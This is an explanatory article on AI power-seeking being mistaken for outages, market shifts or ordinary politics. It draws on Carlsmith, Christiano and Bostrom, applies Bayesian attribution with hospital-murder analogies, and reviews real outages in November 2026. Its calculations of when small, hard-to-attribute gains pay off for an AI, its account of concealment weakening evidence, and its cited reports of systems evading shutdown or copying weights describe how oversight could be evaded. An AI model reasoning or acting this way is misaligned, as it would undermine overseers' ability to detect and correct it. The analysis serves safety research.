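# Misattribution of AI-driven disempowerment to accidents, markets or ordinary politics

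## What it means to blame something else for an AI's gain in power

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can gain resources, access or influence that nobody meant it to have. The effects may look like ordinary events, such as a service failure, a price change, a shift in an office's habits or a political faction's victory. If people blame ordinary causes for something the AI system did, they have no reason to take back what it gained. Writers on AI risk have long argued over whether an AI system would seek power and whether people could stop it. Another question is whether people would recognize the AI system's role before they could stop it.

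Suppose a cloud computing service fails one afternoon. Its customers move their work to a rival that uses an AI system to manage capacity, and most never move back. Over the following year, a parts supplier that uses the same AI system to set its prices takes a fifth of the market from its competitors. Then a short-staffed licensing agency stops having officials reread the assessments that the system drafts. Engineers attribute the outage to a bad configuration file, analysts attribute the supplier's growth to lower costs, and auditors attribute the agency's new practice to a hiring freeze. They may all be right, since a widely used system will benefit from many unrelated events. But if the AI system caused even one of these events, someone has settled on the wrong explanation.

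The phrase "the same AI system" is ambiguous. A model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called weights, rather than from rules written by a programmer. A training run sets the weights by repeatedly trying the model on examples or tasks, scoring the results, and adjusting the weights towards values that score better. An agent is a model set up to take actions through software tools over many steps, such as running code, sending messages or placing orders. One model can run as thousands of agents at once, each with its own passwords and tasks. So the invented case might involve one agent with access to three organisations, or three agents that share only their weights.

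### Power-seeking, disempowerment and the two errors

Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep resources, access or influence because they help with some further goal, even a mundane one. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, illustrates the distinction with an AI system that runs an electricity grid for two towns, A and B. A flaw in its objectives leads it to supply only town A during certain storms. This is harmful, and the system is competently pursuing the wrong objective rather than malfunctioning, but it is not yet seeking power. Although town B would lose electricity in either case, the behavior would become power-seeking if the system hacked into extra computers to work out better ways of supplying town A, or resisted attempts to take away its control of the grid.

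Disempowerment is a lasting loss of people's ability to steer the institutions and resources that govern their lives. Power-seeking can be much more limited. In partial power-seeking, an AI system gains some unauthorised resources, access or influence but falls well short of general control.

The distinction affects how much weight to give the sceptics. People who expect AI systems to seek power usually appeal to "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue power because it helps with so many of them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that an agent will not necessarily pursue power just because power would help it reach its goals, still less pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He would find money useful for many purposes, for example, but would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting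 caught, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. He adds that the known examples of misdirected goals fall far short of catastrophe and often come from very simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests.

This is a good objection to the step from "useful" to "catastrophic". It is much weaker against partial power-seeking, since an agent that takes some unauthorised computing time is closer to committing petty misconduct than a serious crime. Part of Thorstad's evidence about language models is also thin. He asked one whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it gave sound moral reasons for refusing, but a model that gives the right answer may still not act on it. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) collect experiments and incidents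 in which AI systems got around shutdown mechanisms, hid their actions from operators or copied their own weights to other servers. Even so, they wrote that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control did not yet exist. That was in February, five months before the intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Attribution means establishing what caused an event, which system or person acted, and for what purpose. An ordinary cause is any explanation that doesn't require an AI pursuing its own goal, whether a fault, a market force, institutional habit or human politics. Missed detection means blaming an ordinary cause when an AI system's power-seeking was responsible. A false alarm is the opposite mistake, and it also does harm. If the licensing agency's auditors wrongly blame the AI system, the hiring freeze continues, and the manager who dropped the second reading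 to save money can avoid blame.

### Three situations that look alike from outside

Suppose investigators do trace all three events to the one AI system. They still do not know what kind of case they have.

The system may be pursuing a goal that its developers did not intend. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, class this as harm from "misdirected competence" rather than from incompetence. They set out the argument that a system with a goal that people would object to has an incentive to hide it until they can no longer interfere. This makes such a case harder to investigate than a faulty configuration file, because the system may have arranged the evidence to mislead investigators.

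Or the disempowerment may be emergent, meaning that many separate decisions to rely on AI produce it without any system aiming at it. The cloud customers stayed with the rival because moving back was a nuisance, buyers chose the cheaper supplier, and the agency saved on staff. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) includes a category for such cases, covering harms that arise from interactions among several parties and can't be traced to a single agent. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report a related distinction by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio between "active" loss of control, in which an AI system undermines human control, and "passive" loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight.

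The remaining possibility is that a person is using AI to gain power. The supplier's owner might have told an agent to sabotage the cloud service and flatter the agency's managers. In that case the owner was the one seeking power, and the agent was serving its principal, the person or organisation it is meant to act for. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by AI and takeover by the people who control it as separate risks. The agent's activity logs could show much the same break-ins, cover stories and gains in either case.

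The remedies have little in common. Retraining the model might deal with a system that pursues its own goal. It would do almost nothing about emergent disempowerment, because the customers and the agency would simply rely on the retrained version, and an ambitious owner could still pick another tool. This is a reason to distrust definitions that group different problems together. A bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe it, defines a "loss-of-control scenario" so broadly that it covers both a system that subverts oversight and one that operates beyond its intended scope or behaves unpredictably in ways harmful to humanity. Such a broad definition suits a regulator who wants to hear about every incident, but it doesn't help anyone decide how to respond to one.

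Real cases could also mix the three. Carlsmith lists ways an AI system might work through people, including payment, persuasion, blackmail, impersonation and shell companies, so a case with an obvious human culprit might still have an AI system behind it. He also points out that this sort of concealment has limits, because some activities that bring power, such as manufacturing or scientific development, need a lot of infrastructure, which other people notice.

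### From a hidden plan to an ordinary-looking failure

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early and influential version of the worry in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a chapter guide for an online reading group, summarises the four phases of his takeover scenario. First, researchers build an AI system that becomes increasingly helpful in improving itself. The system then takes over the main work of improving itself and becomes far more capable. In the third phase, covert preparation, it forms a long-term plan, pretends to be nice, and escapes human control if it needs to. In the fourth, it is strong enough to carry out the plan openly.

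In Bostrom's covert phase, the AI hides its intentions, so the programmers see a cooperative system and have no strange events to explain. Misattribution becomes the problem only when people see the effects and explain them wrongly. Whether there would be visible effects depends on how readily intelligence turns into power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom the reading guide quotes, doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had compared a supercomputer's relation to humans with a human's relation to a mouse, and Davis asked whether it might be more like an elephant's relation to a mouse. If Davis is right, a system could not plan in secret and then carry out the whole plan at once. It would have to acquire resources gradually, in view of other people, and much would depend on how they explained each gain.

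In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought the stereotype of a malicious AI that surprises its creators was probably wrong, and described two other scenarios.

In the scenario Christiano labels "going out with a whimper", machine learning improves people's ability to achieve what they can measure much more than their ability to achieve what they want. Police forces drive down complaints, at first by reducing crime and eventually by suppressing complaints and hiding their own failures. Investors own ever more profitable companies and try to use the money to affect the world, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. People do get richer for a while. Over the short term, Christiano writes, the forces taking control away from humans do not look so different from corporate lobbying or the familiar trouble with hired managers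 who serve themselves. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. This is close to emergent disempowerment, a theme that *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) later took up. The systems can still be agents that pursue measurable targets very capably, so long as disempowering people is not among the targets. A summary of the debate over Christiano's post carries the heading *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*.

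"Going out with a bang" starts from the idea that training is in effect a search through possible patterns of behaviour that keeps those that score well. A pattern that seeks influence would score well, because doing the task is a good way to gain influence while developers are watching. Christiano does not know how often training would produce such patterns. Because training changes behaviour gradually, he thinks it might settle on roughly the right goals before influence-seeking became sophisticated enough to be effective. If influence-seeking systems did survive training, they would at first be useful and innocuous. That would change during some other crisis, perhaps a war or a serious cyberattack, when automated systems would fail one after another.

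Christiano concedes that people might not easily tell such a cascade from the breakdown of any complex system. The difference he points to appears only afterwards, when people are left with influence-seeking systems they cannot get rid of, which is too late for a useful test. Even specialists can confuse his two stories. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues attach the "whimper" to influence-seeking, which drives the "bang" in Christiano's post. Neither story is evidence that anything of the kind will happen, and Christiano himself says that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be unlikely. The stories add to Bostrom's account a reason to expect that ordinary explanations would be readily available for the early stages.

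### Why correction depends on attribution

Carlsmith writes, however, that in many contexts people may well notice an AI system that seeks power in unintended ways and prevent it from getting or keeping that power. He calls this "correction". A laboratory that sees a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet could easily shut it down, but a system that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers would be much harder to deal with. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to misbehave early, when people can catch them. He also expects bad incidents to lead to product recalls, new laws and tighter standards, much as nuclear accidents contributed to a decline in the use of nuclear power in the United States.

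Each of those responses begins with someone correctly identifying the cause. If people misdiagnose an outage, they will recall the wrong product. Carlsmith compares AI with climate change, where the first calculations of the greenhouse effect date from 1896 and the problem is still growing. He lists ease of attribution among the ways harms from AI might differ, but grants that they might not. He also describes how people could misdiagnose incidents in hindsight. More capable systems can better forecast which attempts people would catch, so visible incidents may become rarer even if the systems' objectives haven't improved. People might then conclude that the earlier incidents came from a lack of intelligence, which progress has fixed.

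The cause also determines what engineers have to fix. Carlsmith compares AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to evade the cleanup. If a bad configuration file took down the cloud service in the invented case, engineers only need to correct the file. If an agent altered the file to draw customers towards the capacity it manages, correcting the file closes one route but leaves the agent with its customers, its passwords and whatever in its weights led it to act that way. Engineers would also have to find the agent and any copies, and cut off their accounts and computers. The developers would then have to retrain the model, because other agents running on the same weights might do the same thing given the same opportunity. Even retraining can miss the cause. Carlsmith warns that a system penalised for lying may learn only to avoid the lies that people would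 detect. If engineers wrongly blamed an agent for a typing error, all this work would be very expensive and would leave the error uncorrected.

Misattribution may also affect whether a system makes the attempt at all. In a later essay (2025), Carlsmith compares an AI system's choice to that of an employee wondering whether to hack the company's payment system. The employee weighs the pay-out, the chance of success, any scruples about the steps along the way, the consequences of failure, and how satisfactory honest work is. In rough form, the attempt is the better option when

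*pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *N*,

where *p* is the chance of success, *S* the value of succeeding once any scruples are taken off, *F* the value of failing and *N* the value of the best permitted alternative. Say *p* is 0.2, *S* is 10, *F* is −5 and *N* is 1. The left side comes to −2, and the system does better to behave. Now let failed attempts pass for outages, so that failing costs nothing and *F* is 0. The left side rises to 2, and the attempt pays.

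This calculation applies only to a system that plans, sticks to its plans, understands what power would do for it and cares about results far enough in the future to use what it gains. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task, for example, may have no time to profit from stolen computing power. Carlsmith thinks existing agents already meet many of these conditions, but he finds it much less clear that the incentives would favour going rogue, unless the system is so powerful that it would be almost certain to succeed.

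## How to weigh an AI cause against an ordinary one

Someone investigating the hypothetical cloud outage would compare two explanations. Either an engineer made a typing error in the configuration file, or an AI agent changed the file deliberately. Engineers mistype things every day, while sabotage by an AI agent is, as far as anyone knows, rare. A rare cause can still be the right one, and statisticians have a standard way to calculate how much evidence is needed to show that it is.

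Hospitals provide the closest real parallel. When an unusual number of patients die in the care of one nurse or doctor, investigators have to weigh murder against chance and the ordinary reasons patients die. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Royal Statistical Society, sets out how to do this. In most murder inquiries the police know that someone killed the victim, but in these cases they don't. A summary from the society therefore starts with two questions: whether the deaths could have had another cause, and, if they were murders, whether the suspect was responsible. With AI, investigators would likewise have to ask whether any system sought power at all before asking which one.

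### Odds and likelihood ratios

The method is Bayes' rule, which is simplest when written with odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds compare the probabilities of the two explanations before considering the evidence of the particular case. They usually start from the base rate, which is how often each kind of cause occurs. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds, which compare the probabilities of the explanations after considering the evidence.

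Suppose, using invented numbers, that the prior odds that an AI system's power-seeking lies behind a series of incidents are 1 to 1,000, and that each incident is five times as probable under this explanation as under an ordinary one. The first incident raises the odds to 5 to 1,000, the fourth to 625 to 1,000, and the fifth to about 3 to 1 in favour of the AI explanation. If each incident is only 1.2 times as probable under the AI explanation, it takes 38 incidents to reach even odds.

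Prior odds are often a matter of judgement, and Green and colleagues accept that people may reasonably start from different ones. A sceptic who starts at 1 to 1,000,000 would need nine incidents with a likelihood ratio of 5 to reach even odds, which is only four more. With a ratio of 1.2, the sceptic would need 76. People who disagree widely about base rates can therefore reach agreement fairly quickly, but only if the evidence is good.

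The multiplication is valid only if the incidents are independent, meaning that one incident doesn't make the next more likely under either explanation. Suppose one faulty software update caused all five incidents. After the first, the other four would be expected whether or not an AI system had tampered with the update, so they would add almost no evidence, and the odds would stay near 1 to 200 instead of reaching 3 to 1. Green and colleagues describe a rise in deaths on an English neonatal ward that aroused suspicions of misconduct, with each new death looking like further evidence against a person. A statistician then identified the date when the rise began, and a doctor recognised it as the day the hospital's supplier of milk formula changed.

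A connection between incidents can also strengthen the case for an AI cause. If five failures that looked unrelated all sent business to capacity managed by the same AI agent, the pattern could be stronger evidence than the five failures taken separately. But the investigators would need to have had some reason to look for that pattern beforehand, because among thousands of failures and hundreds of widely used systems, somebody will always find a system that benefited from five of them.

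The Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk went to prison partly because of mistakes like these. At her trial in 2003, a criminologist put the probability of so many deaths on her shifts by chance at 1 in 342 million. He had calculated a probability for each of three hospitals and multiplied them together. This is wrong even if the hospitals are independent, because the product shrinks with every hospital added, however unremarkable the figures. Statisticians who also corrected for biased data and an unrealistic model thought the true figure might be as high as 1 in 25. The deaths also had an ordinary explanation, since her ward had begun taking babies with genetic birth defects from intensive care at about the time her managers trusted her with harder work. A court acquitted her in 2010.

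Even if the figure of 1 in 342 million had been correct, it would have been the probability of at least that many deaths if she was innocent, not the probability that she was innocent. Confusing the two is known as the prosecutor's fallacy. Green and colleagues put the prior odds that any particular medical professional is a serial killer at around one in millions, so coincidence might still be the better explanation even if the cluster of deaths was a million times more probable under murder.

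An AI system's presence at a failure is similarly weak evidence that it caused the failure. On one hospital ward, most deaths occurred in the morning, when most nurses were on duty, so for most full-time nurses, more deaths occurred during their shifts than outside them. A capacity-management agent that runs in half of all data centres will be present at about half of all data-centre failures. If companies give it the most fragile systems to manage, it will be present at more than half.

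Nobody has a good base rate for AI power-seeking. Counts of known incidents omit undetected cases, may include false alarms, and go out of date as companies give agents more access. The prior should also depend on the case. Suppose a changed configuration file caused an outage. The odds that an AI agent changed it are close to zero if no agent could write to the file. They are higher if an agent had write access and would gain from the outage, though perhaps still much lower than the odds of a typing error.

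### Rare causes and false alarms

The same arithmetic limits what automatic monitoring can do. In another invented example, a monitor checks a million events, ten of which are power-seeking by an AI system. It catches 99% of the real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It raises about ten true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so roughly one alarm in a hundred is real.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) works through this problem for software that monitors computer networks for break-ins. In its example, a small office's computers generate 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the office's only security officer would get about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of alarms would be real even if the software caught every intrusion. For two-thirds of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would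 have to fall to about 1 in 100,000. At that rate, 58% of alarms would still be real if the software caught only 70% of intrusions. The share of alarms that were real therefore depended much more on how rarely the software flagged innocent events than on how many intrusions it caught.

Axelsson found few real figures, so he chose these rates as reasonable assumptions. He also knew of no experiments on how many false alarms security staff would tolerate, so he relied on studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants. These suggested that most operators would have stopped trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false.

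Monitors for AI agents are already around that level. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) examined 510 alarms from mainstream monitors and found that between 39.4% and 57.9% were false, depending on the monitor and the dataset. These percentages come from collections of recorded agent behaviour. If unsafe behaviour is much rarer in ordinary use, a higher proportion of the same monitors' alarms would be false. Reviewers can't rely on checking the highest scores first, because the monitors often gave true and false alarms similar scores.

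Such alarms can still be useful. In the example with a million events, an alarm raises the probability of power-seeking from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100, which may well justify an hour of somebody's time. A second check with the same error rates would cut the 1,000 false alarms to about one and keep nearly all of the real cases, but only if the two checks' errors were independent. If the same harmless behaviour sets off both checks, the second will mostly repeat the first one's errors.

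A second check has to add evidence that the first did not use. Evidence published by Britain's Thirlwall Inquiry describes a statistical method applied to the death rates of 1,009 family doctors. Twelve of them crossed the alarm threshold between 1993 and 1999, including Harold Shipman, who was convicted in 2000 of murdering 15 patients. Eleven of the twelve worked in areas with more care homes than average, an ordinary reason for a doctor to have more patients die. Another test on the same death rates would not have distinguished a murderer from a doctor with many frail patients. Statistical screens for cartels likewise pick out markets for somebody to investigate.

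Further investigation settled the question about Shipman. Police learned that someone had altered patients' wills in his favour, and then found lethal doses of sedatives in healthy patients and medical records changed to make them look ill. A high number of care homes can hardly explain altered wills. In the earlier example's terms, a single piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 counts as much as 38 incidents with a ratio of 1.2 each. Green and colleagues also point out that lowering the alarm threshold reduces missed detections but causes more false alarms, whereas gathering more and different evidence can reduce both.

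### Why the evidence may not separate the causes

A likelihood ratio near 1 means that the evidence is about equally probable under either explanation, so collecting more of the same hardly changes the odds. This can happen even if no person or system is trying to hide anything. Suppose an agency relies more and more on an AI system because its drafts are good. The system would have a reason to write good drafts whether it sought influence or only did what its developers intended. Both explanations predict the growing reliance, so measuring it more carefully can't help auditors choose between them.

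In other cases the two causes would leave different evidence, but nobody records or keeps it. A log of every change to the configuration file, with the account that made it, might show at once whether an engineer or an agent was responsible. If the company deletes its logs after a week and the investigation starts after a month, investigators have only the changed file, and either could have changed it. Hospitals have the same problem with times of death. Green and colleagues note that doctors in some countries often round the time to the hour or half-hour, and sometimes to the day, which can move a death from one nurse's shift to another's.

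Deliberate concealment also pushes the ratio towards 1, since a system that hides its part in an event is trying to leave the evidence an ordinary cause would have left. A careful search that finds no signs of misconduct normally counts in the suspect's favour, sometimes strongly, but it counts for less if the suspect could have removed the signs.

If a capable AI system would have left no trace, then finding no trace is roughly as probable under the AI explanation as under the ordinary one, so the odds of an AI cause stay at 1 to 1,000. Anyone who treats a clean log as a sign that the system hid its actions would have to suspect every clean log. Possible concealment is a reason to look for records that the suspected system could not have reached, but it isn't evidence that the system did anything.

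### Would a weak system be caught?

Sceptics can object that the worry depends on an AI system having just the right level of ability. A system clever enough to repeatedly pass off its actions as ordinary events could also do something much bigger, while a weaker system would make mistakes and people would catch it.

Repetition gives this objection real force. Let *d* be the chance that people correctly attribute any one act to the system. If the acts are independent, the chance that *n* of them all escape correct attribution is

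(1 − *d*)^*n*.

If *d* is 5%, the chance that all 50 acts escape detection is about 8%. People will therefore very probably catch the system before it has done much, even though they catch only one act in twenty. If *d* is 0.5%, the chance that all 50 escape is about 78%, and it falls to 8% only after about 500 acts. Whether the objection succeeds depends largely on whether *d* is nearer to 5% or to 0.5%, and no one has measured *d*.

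*d* could be low even for a system of modest ability, because people have to notice an event and then identify its cause. *d* is therefore the chance that they notice the event multiplied by the chance that, having noticed it, they identify the cause. Customers who lost service in the outages of November 2026 would almost certainly have noticed, but they couldn't learn the cause just from noticing. If people notice every act but trace only one in 200 to the system, *d* is 0.5%. Shipman's colleagues noticed that his patients were dying at an unusual rate, but when the police investigated in 1998, they at first found too little evidence to charge him.

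Shipman's case also counts against the idea that anyone who can stay hidden could do far more. Investigators suspected that he had killed as many as 250 people. If the acts were independent, a killer would need a *d* below 0.3% to have a one-in-two chance of killing that many people undetected. Shipman managed this largely because of his position as a family doctor. Some of his patients would have died in any year, and he could alter their records himself. He did not need abilities that would have let him take over the health service. An AI system with ordinary abilities might be in a similar position if its mistakes and its unauthorised gains both looked like routine faults, and if people relied on its own reports to tell them apart. One murderer can't establish how often this happens, and Shipman is famous partly because such cases are so rare.

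Ability also varies from task to task. Carlsmith notes a wide range between "better than human" and "arbitrarily capable", and says a system could outperform people at some important tasks but not others. An agent might be very good at managing software but have no means of running a factory or winning a war. What it can get away with also depends on the opposition. Carlsmith expects a world with capable AI systems to have much better ways of detecting and constraining them, partly because people will use other AI systems to do it, and this supports the sceptics. But he also suggests that the ability to see the benefits of power may be closely related to the ability to see the danger of getting caught. If systems gain the second ability soon after the first, the period in which clumsy systems give themselves away could be very short, or might not happen at all.

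The formula assumes that each act is traced or missed independently, which can make detection look less likely or more likely than it is. An investigator who traces one act to a system will go back over the others and may find dozens that were missed. Acts of the same kind may also form a pattern that makes later ones easier to trace. But the acts can also all go unattributed for the same reason. If there's a 50% chance that the organisation keeps no useful records, so that *d* is 0 for every act, and a 50% chance that it keeps good ones and *d* is 10%, the average is still 5%. But the chance that all 50 acts escape attribution rises from 8% to about 50%. The sceptic's argument is therefore strong where a system acts across many organisations with different records and investigators, but much weaker where the system repeats one kind of act in one place that keeps poor records.

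### Small gains or one large attempt

A system that could escape attribution would still need a reason to prefer small gains to a single attempt at taking control. The earlier comparison of *pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* with *N* can show when it would have one. In this example, which again uses invented values, *N*, the value of behaving, is 0. A large attempt has a 2% chance of success and is worth 1,000 if it succeeds. If it fails, it loses the system 30, because people then retrain it or shut it down. The attempt's expected value is 20 − 29.4, or −9.4. A small gain is worth only 1, but it fails, with the same loss of 30, only if people correctly attribute it. If *d*, the chance that they do, is 0.5%, the expected value is about 0.85. The system does better to take the small gain, although the large prize is worth a thousand times as much.

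With *d* at 5%, the small gain has an expected value of −0.55, and the system does better by behaving. The result also depends on the odds of the large attempt, which at a 5% chance of success would be worth 21.5 and would beat both alternatives. So the argument for small gains applies to systems that have little chance of taking control but a good chance of having their actions mistaken for an ordinary cause. Many systems might fit neither condition, and the calculation doesn't cover systems that don't weigh their options this way or that care about staying within their permissions.

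Small gains also become riskier as they add up, if a system that is found out would lose everything it has gathered so far. In the same example, the next act stops being worthwhile once the system holds about 169 units if *d* is 0.5%, or about 19 units if *d* is 2%. A cautious system might therefore stop at partial power-seeking. It would have less reason to stop if its earlier gains, such as control over the records that investigators use, made the next act harder to attribute.

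It might also do nothing for now. Carlsmith describes systems that behave well long after deployment because openly seeking power isn't yet worth the risk, and that change course when some disruption makes it worthwhile. Until then, such a system would produce no incidents for anyone to misattribute. But waiting is risky, because developers often replace and retrain their models, and a system that waits for a perfect opportunity may no longer exist when it comes. A system that expects to be replaced within months has more reason to take what it can now, provided it can use a small gain in the time it has left.

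When developers catch an AI system overstepping its authority in small ways, they train the behaviour out or withdraw the model. This removes the systems whose acts are easy to attribute to AI. It leaves the systems that don't seek power, along with any that are waiting to seek it and any whose acts are mistaken for accidents, market forces or ordinary politics.

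## Outages: why failures in complex systems hide their causes

An outage would give an AI system good cover, because large technical systems often fail without sabotage and even their owners can struggle to explain why. Accident researchers explained both facts long before AI agents became a concern.

### Accidents with many causes

The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the controls had signalled it to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. Perrow argued that two properties make such accidents inevitable in some systems. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways the designers didn't plan and the operators can't readily see. Tight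 coupling means that one event follows another quickly, leaving little chance to stop the sequence. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department rarely disrupts the others. A dam is tightly coupled, but people can understand how it works. A nuclear plant has both properties, so small faults will sometimes combine faster than anyone can understand them. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, and he thought most accidents had simpler causes.

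Richard Cook, a physician who studied medical errors, took a similar view in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998). He wrote that complex systems always contain many latent faults and keep running because people and backups compensate for them. In his view, a disaster requires several faults to coincide, so it is a mistake to name one "root cause". He attributed the habit to a social need to blame something specific.

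Investigators still have to stop somewhere, and the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen observed that they tend to trace events back until they reach something familiar that they know how to fix. In the invented cloud outage, the engineers find a bad configuration file, restore the old one and see the service return. Their explanation is true and is enough for the repair, so they have no practical reason to ask who changed the file or why the automatic checks passed it. If an AI agent changed it, they have stopped one step too early to find out. If the outage needed five conditions, the agent only had to supply one. The other four would be real faults that engineers could find and fix, and the recovery would seem to confirm the diagnosis.

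A search for broken parts can also fail because nothing is broken. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply a safety engineering method that treats accidents as failures of control to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They point out that a system containing AI can cause harm even when every component behaves as intended. Their method helps an analyst find where people could lose control, but it doesn't examine whether an AI system has the right goals, so it would not show that causing this loss of control was one of the system's goals.

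### The outages of 12 to 17 November 2026

Microsoft 365, an email and office service, failed worldwide on 12 November and stayed down for almost 24 hours. The defect that caused the outage dated from July. According to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage*, it was in a fix for an earlier problem that Microsoft had installed on its gateway servers, which handle users' connections. The fix ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble, but under heavy load it made tasks queue for the same resource until the server stalled. Load tests missed this because Microsoft's laboratories concentrated on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, and the queues were worse on newer ones, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*.

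Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that combined to expose the defect. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the messaging service Teams had moved onto the gateways that served email, and North American demand was at its daily peak. Microsoft says that even together, these conditions would have been harmless without the defect. As servers stalled, an automatic system meant to protect users sent them to the servers that still worked, which then stalled too. In less than two hours, this had spread the failure to most of the gateway. Barriers between groups of servers should have contained it, but they failed because of what Microsoft called a separate issue.

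The outage fits both Perrow's and Cook's accounts of how complex systems fail. One Microsoft executive said the component had been through "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*. After the first urgent alert, engineers needed about three hours to establish that the problem was failing servers rather than increased traffic. They exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 separate chats, and according to an internal memo, scattered diagnostic data made it hard to keep a shared record of hypotheses and decisions. Microsoft now plans to have AI agents help analyse such data. That may well speed up the next diagnosis, but anyone who suspected an agent of causing an outage would need records that the agents had not handled.

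On the afternoon of Friday 13 November, instability spread through 17 of the 22 centres from which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) directs long-distance air traffic. The FAA halted departures across the country for more than four hours, the longest such halt since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds had overwhelmed ageing equipment. The network settled once L3Harris, the contractor that runs it, blocked two sites, one in Texas and one in Arkansas, where L3Harris had been installing a new router. This is good evidence of where the flood of data began, but the reason for it remained in dispute. Four explanations had been given by 2 December, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground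 stop* (2026), MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* and AVweb's *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage*.

| Who gave it | Cause named | Remedy it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Hewlett Packard Enterprise, owner of the device's maker | L3Harris had switched on a broadcasting feature that the device didn't need | Configure the device differently |
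| L3Harris | Two types of router were incompatible, and a recent switch from copper wire to fibre made this worse | New software from the manufacturer |
| Bryan Bedford, head of the FAA | A technician forced the installation through on a faulty fibre line, which set off a flood on the backup copper line | Closer supervision of the contractor and a change to the network's design |
| Sean Duffy, Transportation Secretary | L3Harris misconfigured a sound router and monitored the network poorly | Stricter oversight, perhaps with another company watching the network |

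All four could be true, and none seems complete. At a Senate hearing reported in AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop*, Senator Maria Cantwell asked why this installation had brought down the network when 68 earlier ones had caused no incident. After the failure, the FAA switched off the broadcasting feature on more than 60 other routers. If the feature had been running on those routers, it can't have been enough on its own to cause a flood. The companies and Duffy each named a fault that was mainly somebody else's, although Duffy admitted that the FAA's oversight had fallen short. Duffy also said L3Harris had not handed over its logs, while the company said officials had been reading them at its headquarters since 14 November. Duffy has asked his department's inspector general to investigate.

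Less is public about the other four failures. On 16 November a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed transactions for its own customers and people at other banks sending them money. The same day, United Airlines held or delayed departing flights for more than 90 minutes after pilots reported losing aircraft data, according to Protos' *LIVE* (2026). On 17 November Apple's App Store and music service went down, and Apple blamed an internal update. The classified network of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, also failed that day during what the agency called routine maintenance. TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026) noted that not every company had identified a cause, and it lists no official explanation for United.

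### Denials that came before the diagnosis

Many people on social media blamed cyberattacks or rogue AI. A reporter asked California's governor whether people should stock up on food and toilet paper. Officials and companies quickly reassured them, often before knowing what had gone wrong. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that Microsoft first said publicly that the problem was "not related to cyber or AI" and blamed an earlier upgrade of network capacity. In later reports, Microsoft blamed the July fix instead. On 14 November Bedford said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related". IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) notes that his investigators were still looking for the faulty equipment at the time. Three days later Duffy told reporters that the root cause was not yet clear.

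Marcus Rogers, who runs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue University, objected to this in the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’*. He asked how a company that doesn't know the cause can know that it wasn't an attack. Logically, he goes too far, since an investigator can rule out one cause before finding the right one. For example, a door log may rule out an intruder long before anyone learns why a lamp fell over. But ruling out a cause reliably takes a thorough search, and a day is not long to search a national network.

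Officials mostly described searching for attackers. In *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026), the FBI's deputy director says that the bureau's cyber teams took part from the first day and found no sign of malicious activity. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the failures had nothing to do with a cybercriminal, a hostile actor or another country. An AI agent working inside a company with its own valid password is none of these, so an investigator could truthfully rule out an intrusion without having looked at what the company's own agents did. Microsoft and the FAA did specifically deny that AI played a role, and Microsoft later repeated that "AI tooling" had not caused its outage. How much that statement rules out depends on whether it covers the writing and testing of the July fix or only the events of November.

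These gaps don't make an AI cause more likely. The FAA's denial has held up well, because later evidence points to one technician at one site, who had tried the same installation on 21 October and failed.

### AI as an indirect cause

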